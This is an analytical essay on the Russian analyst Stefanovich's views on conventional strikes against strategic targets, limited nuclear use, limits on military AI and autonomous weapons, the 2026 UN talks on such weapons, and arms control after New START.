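By autumn 2025 Stefanovich could point to real attacks on strategic targets. In PIR Center's *Chapter 2. Nuclear Weapons*, he lists Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian heavy bombers, air bases and early-warning radars, and Russian strikes on Ukraine's arms factories and energy system. In the Middle East, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, and American bombers hit Iranian nuclear sites with conventional bombs. Iran fired back at headquarters, refineries and air bases in Israel, and at American communications equipment in Qatar.

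He concludes that conventional weapons can disrupt strategic targets, but that destroying them completely is hard and takes a lot of time and munitions. This also weakens the first step of his disarming-strike scenario. A surprise attack might destroy many bombers on the ground, but the attacker would lose the advantage of surprise if the strike took weeks to complete.

Israel and the United States struck Iran again in 2026, but Stefanovich (2026) deliberately did not discuss these attacks in *STRATDELA #40*. On 3 November he told Govorit Moskva that Iran had built a corps of scientists and engineers that could sustain itself despite Israeli killings and strikes on infrastructure. He said only diplomacy or the complete destruction of Iran could solve the problem.

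He also concludes that escalation isn't automatic. Russia didn't respond with nuclear weapons when Ukraine damaged part of its nuclear bomber force. He notes that dual-capable bombers, which can carry nuclear or conventional weapons, are also a liability, because their usefulness in ordinary wars gives an enemy good reason to attack them.

The evidence is encouraging but limited. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so we can't infer from its restraint how a nuclear power reacts when it is losing its deterrent. Russia lost some bombers, but not its submarines or most of its land-based missiles. Bogdanov and colleagues judged that the risk of nuclear escalation over Ukraine had risen again from late September 2025, mainly because both sides were expanding their deep strikes.

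In 2024 Stefanovich wrote that Russia's long-range conventional missiles, including hypersonic ones, had produced no truly strategic effect in Ukraine, though they had damaged the energy system and weapons stockpiles. He wondered whether the planning was poor, the missiles performed badly, or analysts had expected too much of them. Ukraine, meanwhile, had hit infrastructure of Russia's nuclear forces fairly effectively with old Soviet reconnaissance drones converted into attack drones.

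His conclusion was not reassuring. If conventional missiles can't do the strategic jobs Russia planned for them, Moscow may rely more on nuclear weapons.

### Limited nuclear use

Stefanovich thinks that if a country losing a conventional war exploded one nuclear weapon, perhaps over empty sea, to frighten its enemy into stopping, it would probably make the war worse. Some strategists think this could work, but in PIR Center's *Chapter 2. Nuclear Weapons, Nuclear War and Strategic Nuclear Arms Control* (2024), he argues that deterrence is psychological and nobody can predict how leaders would react to a nuclear explosion in the middle of a violent war. Both Russian and Western analysts describe the war in Ukraine as existential, which makes either side less likely to back down.

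He accepts that nuclear weapons could help on the battlefield, for instance against ships or fortified areas, but the enemy could respond by escalating. He is equally critical of the Western idea of answering Russian nuclear use with a massive conventional strike on the forces involved, which he says would create the conditions for a "nuclear apocalypse". To Russian planners, such a strike would look much like the start of the disarming attack they fear.

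By autumn 2025 he was describing the belief that limited nuclear use can restore deterrence as "a terminal stage of the flawed logic". He thinks the logic is flawed because each side means its threats as a warning, but the other sees them as preparation for an attack. In the November 2026 interview, he said nuclear weapons were becoming more important to states' military security, and his account of American interest in shorter-range weapons followed the same pattern.

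Dmitry Trenin, who works at the same IMEMO centre, takes nearly the opposite position. In PIR Center's *Key takeaways of the Speakers at the Round Table*, he argues that the fear of nuclear weapons has faded, and that Russia should raise the level of intimidation and allow for "escalation for the sake of de-escalation". He thinks this might be the last argument that could prevent a nuclear war. This approach depends on a frightened opponent choosing to stop, and Stefanovich says nobody can count on that reaction.

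## Which limits on military AI and autonomous weapons does he think possible?

Stefanovich prefers limits that both sides accept to Trenin's approach of frightening opponents into restraint, though he expects only modest limits on AI. In 2019 he wrote that outside restrictions were hard to discuss while Russia was bringing AI into so many parts of its forces. He thought governments could still tell each other what they wanted AI for, and that this would make unintended escalation less likely.

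### Autonomous weapons

Stefanovich accepts a common ethical objection to lethal autonomous weapons, that they blur human responsibility. If one hits a bus, the commander can blame the software, and the programmers can say they never meant it for a road full of civilians. But in his 2025 article he says it is unrealistic to abolish all autonomy in combat systems.

He treats this as too obvious to need an argument, and for defensive weapons he is probably right. If a ship's radar first detects a sea-skimming missile 28 kilometres away, travelling at 700 metres a second, the crew has 40 seconds before it hits. A crew that had to approve every shot would often be too late, so since about 1980 navies have had guns that can find and fire at incoming missiles automatically. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a drone used to hunt people in a town, because its operator usually has more than 40 seconds.

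He asks for some transparency rather than abolition. It would cover the chain between the operator and the weapon, for instance in anti-ship missiles and air defences, and the procedures that officers follow when they use decision-support systems. A navy could disclose who may switch a weapon to automatic, over what area, and whether the operator can call it back, without showing the code. But some of the answers would help an enemy. If a navy admits that its drones return home when they lose their radio link, for example, its enemies will know to jam the link.

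Disclosure would also reveal little about how carefully people use their controls. In a footnote, Stefanovich cites Lavender, software that Israel used to designate targets in Gaza, as a case of people approving a machine's suggestions. The magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target, an account that Israel's military disputed. Someone approved each strike, but 20 seconds is barely enough time to read a name and an address. Lavender shows why people argue over "meaningful human control", the principle that people must keep real, informed control over the use of force.

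### When two countries' machines meet

In 2019, Stefanovich expected autonomous systems "under different flags" to encounter each other, and he thought this deserved close attention whether or not the countries involved were friendly.

Suppose North and South each send an armed drone boat to patrol the same strait. North has programmed its boat to point its targeting radar at any vessel within a kilometre. South has programmed its boat to treat a targeting radar as the start of an attack and to shoot first. Each rule seems sensible to the people who wrote it, but when the boats drift within a kilometre of each other, one of them is sinking a few seconds later, though nobody in either capital gave an order.

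Stefanovich called for "good old international law" here and wrote that no "rule-based order" would be enough, a jab at a phrase Western governments like. By international law he meant additions to the relevant conventions, and bilateral agreements to prevent incidents. He didn't name the conventions or draft any terms.

An obvious model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships would stay clear of each other and not simulate attacks. It relied on captains to judge what was dangerous. A version for drone boats would have to replace that judgement with numerical limits, such as a minimum distance, and would probably require a signal marking a vessel as uncrewed.

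This may be his most practical idea about AI, because it regulates behaviour that the other side can see. South's navy can check whether North's boat stays two kilometres away without knowing anything about its software. Even good evidence wouldn't end every argument. In March 2023 Washington said a Russian fighter had hit a US drone over the Black Sea and released video from the drone, but Moscow still denied that the two aircraft had touched.

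### The UN talks

The main forum for new law on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that already restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, according to PIR Center's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament*. They decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

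The convention's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons has made some progress on definitions. Its draft *Rolling text* (2025) describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The experts agreed on this only provisionally. They adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, their chair told a UN preparatory committee.

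Russia opposes new rules on autonomous weapons. In October 2026 a senior Foreign Ministry official told Interfax that Moscow didn't support the "instant ban" that some "radical" states wanted. Another official, Konstantin Vorontsov, said in November that existing international law fully covers autonomous weapons and that further restrictions would be premature, according to RT.

The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

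Most delegations had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how they gave up this goal in stages on the last night of the talks. At about 2 a.m. the draft still told states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. Løvold belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news reports agree with him about the result. States will elaborate an instrument by 2028, which may or may not be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree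 to more talks* (2026).

No statement by Stefanovich about these talks has been found. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held a round table on autonomous weapons in December 2021, and the programme lists him as a speaker on AI and strategic weapons, but no account of his remarks has been found. His 2019 call for additions to conventions is in tension with the Russian government's view that existing law is enough. It doesn't flatly contradict that view, because a rule about how drone boats pass each other wouldn't limit how many Russia could build.

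### Is the American case for human control cynical?

Stefanovich criticizes the United States much more sharply over nuclear weapons. In 2025 he wrote that Washington was trying to impose its own views on meaningful human control, above all in nuclear command systems. He thought this ignored how sensitive the subject is and looked "rather cynical", because the United States wants AI in its own nuclear forces.

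He had evidence for the last part. The head of US Strategic Command had said that AI would enhance nuclear command and control. The American defence company Anduril had won a contract for its Lattice software to process military satellite data autonomously, including early-warning data.

A government can use AI in its nuclear forces and sincerely promise to keep people in charge of launches, and Stefanovich would be unlikely to call Russia cynical for doing both. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes benefits of using AI for maintenance and operational planning, and its principles for using AI safely include meaningful human control over nuclear decisions. Stefanovich himself thinks AI in early warning can make nuclear war less likely, and he has written approvingly of Russian work on AI for maintaining missiles.

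Washington had also made its own commitment before it asked anything of others. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over that decision. It is hard to say that the United States is imposing a view when its main rival shares it, and Stefanovich concedes that China supports the American position "to some extent".

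Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November 2026. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but no written statement released after the talks contained it, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

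Part of his complaint still holds, because the promise requires Washington to give up very little. A president who ordered a launch based solely on a machine's output, the danger Stefanovich described in 2019, would not have broken it. SIPRI warns that opaque recommendations from software can also bias a leader towards acting, and that wouldn't break the 2024 understanding either. The American wording of 2022 is stricter because it also covers the information that reaches the president, but nobody outside the US government can check whether Washington keeps to it.

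The promise does rule out giving a machine the authority to launch, an option Stefanovich once thought might return to Russia's agenda. His 2025 article doesn't propose that Russia make the same promise.

### Declarations, doctrines and definitions

Because universal rules on new technology are so hard to agree on, Stefanovich suggests that countries state on their own what they consider acceptable and what would lead to rapid escalation. His examples include Russia's pledge not to be the first to place weapons in space and the American initiative on the responsible military use of AI. He praises the American initiative, though two pages earlier he calls American views on nuclear AI cynical. He says such statements are far from ideal but may be good enough as first steps.

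An opponent can learn from a declaration of this sort where the danger lies, and the country's own officers and contractors get a written rule. Stefanovich doesn't explain how anyone would verify a promise about software. The United States has opposed Russia's space pledge partly because nobody could check it, and software is harder to check than satellites, which other countries can at least track. Two drones can look identical when only one needs an operator's approval to fire. A technician could remove that requirement overnight with a software update, so an inspector who read the code one day couldn't vouch for it the next. Few armed forces would let a rival read the code anyway, since the rival could learn from it how to defeat the weapon.

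He also thinks published strategy documents can help. Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 lists drones, hypersonic weapons, directed-energy weapons and anti-satellite weapons in orbit among the new threats, by his account, so foreign planners can see which of their programmes alarm Moscow. But nuclear powers deliberately keep it unclear what would make them use nuclear weapons, as he notes in his autumn 2025 chapter for the PIR Center, so their published doctrines are better evidence of what they fear than of what they will do.

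A shared glossary may be more necessary for AI than for most subjects. The Rocket Forces' definition of AI covers old expert systems, while many people now use the term only for machine learning. If Moscow and Washington both promised to keep AI out of launch decisions, they could mean different things, and a system like Perimeter might break one country's promise but not the other's. Stefanovich cites as a precedent a lexicon of space security terms that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research published in 2023. He admits that a glossary won't solve everything and "could become a problem in itself". Governments would presumably fight over the definitions, given that the experts in Geneva needed years to describe one kind of weapon.

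He wants the glossary mainly to help Track II talks, in which he has often taken part. He thinks officials and experts should use their discussions to find out in good faith what each side fears, without dismissing the other's worries as imaginary. A Russian expert could learn, for example, whether Americans think their image-recognition software could find mobile launchers, and an American could learn how many Russians believe it already does. Such talks involve nothing that needs verifying, but experts can't commit their governments, and the Americans in the room may not be the ones designing the software.

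### A narrow deal on missiles

Missiles are easier to limit than software because they are large and have to be based somewhere. In his 2024 chapter for the PIR Center, Stefanovich suggested that Russia and the United States could agree not to deploy land-based hypersonic missiles in Europe. At first, each country would use its own satellites and sensors (national technical means) to check that the other was complying. He called such an agreement a relatively easy first step and hoped its success would lead to similar deals on other conventional weapons.

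Satellites can spot new bases and large launchers, though they may not show whether a launcher carries a hypersonic missile or an ordinary one. Banning a missile is an attractive way to limit AI because the ban also covers the missile's software, without anyone having to inspect the guidance code.

His model was Russia's moratorium on deploying missiles that the INF Treaty had banned. After the treaty ended in 2019, Vladimir Putin said Russia would not deploy them in any region unless American ones appeared there first, and in 2020 he also offered mutual checks. In the autumn 2025 chapter, Stefanovich called the failed initiative "an easy win for everyone". NATO disagreed because it believed Russia had already deployed a banned missile. In August 2025, Russia declared that it no longer felt bound by the moratorium.

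The narrow deal has become harder since he proposed it, because the Oreshnik is bound for Belarus and Moscow might now have to withdraw a missile rather than refrain from sending one.

The 2024 chapter also suggests a new category of "escalation-threatening" weapons. It would cover arms that stand on high alert in peacetime, can strike deep behind the front, and can be used for signalling or reconnaissance close to an opponent's forces, including in exercises. States could give early notice of certain activities or keep such weapons out of sensitive areas. Like the rules for drone boats, these limits concern where weapons go and what they do, so an opponent could check many of them from outside.

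But Stefanovich explains why Moscow might reject even these. He writes that many people in Russia and China see American "risk reduction" as a way to keep up the pressure, for instance with bomber flights, while avoiding punishment for it. He thinks it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to reduce nuclear risks without a comprehensive settlement.

### The security equation and the end of New START

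He favours a comprehensive settlement, the security equation, which is Russia's proposal for a single negotiation on all strategic arms. Its aim is to remove any incentive for a first strike.

Suppose South has 100 nuclear warheads. North's nuclear missiles could destroy 60 of them in a surprise attack, and its interceptors could stop 15 of the remaining 40, so 25 would hit North. The two countries sign a treaty that freezes their nuclear forces. North then buys precise conventional missiles that can destroy another 20 of South's warheads. Now only 20 would survive the attack and five would get past the interceptors, so South has lost most of its deterrent even though North has not broken the treaty.

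A treaty based on the security equation would also count the conventional missiles and the interceptors. But suppose North improves the software that tells warheads from decoys, and its interceptors stop 20 warheads instead of 15. South's last five warheads would no longer get through, even though North had added no weapons that could be counted. Even the broadest version of the Russian proposal would struggle with AI, because AI changes how well the listed weapons work. Negotiators could probably allow for this only indirectly, by setting the limit on interceptors low enough to leave a margin.

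The proposal's breadth also causes problems. Nobody knows how many interceptors should count as one warhead, and each side will want the other's best weapons on the list. In October 2025 Putin named novel delivery systems, intermediate-range missiles, nuclear-powered attack submarines, tactical nuclear weapons and the arsenals of all nuclear powers as possible subjects. Stefanovich considers the equation a good foundation for talks, but it seems more useful as an agenda than as the outline of a single treaty.

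New START, which covered a much smaller part of this, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier, ending data exchanges and ruling out inspections. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the treaty's limits for another year. Stefanovich described the offer as unconditional, but the statement he quotes in the same chapter says it would work only if the United States acted "in a similar spirit" and did nothing to upset the balance.

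Trump turned down the offer when the treaty expired and called for a new, modernised one. About a week later, Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Neither country could properly check whether the other was doing so. Satellite images show silos and bombers, but not how many warheads are on each missile, which inspectors used to check.

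By September 2026 Stefanovich was asking for legally binding limits on what states may do, which go further than declarations. In *Стабильная стратегичность* he argued that long-term peaceful coexistence requires such limits, as well as knowing the other side's real red lines and not crossing them. But that November he said that neither Moscow nor Beijing was interested in three-way talks, so the governments that would have to agree on these limits haven't yet settled who should negotiate them.
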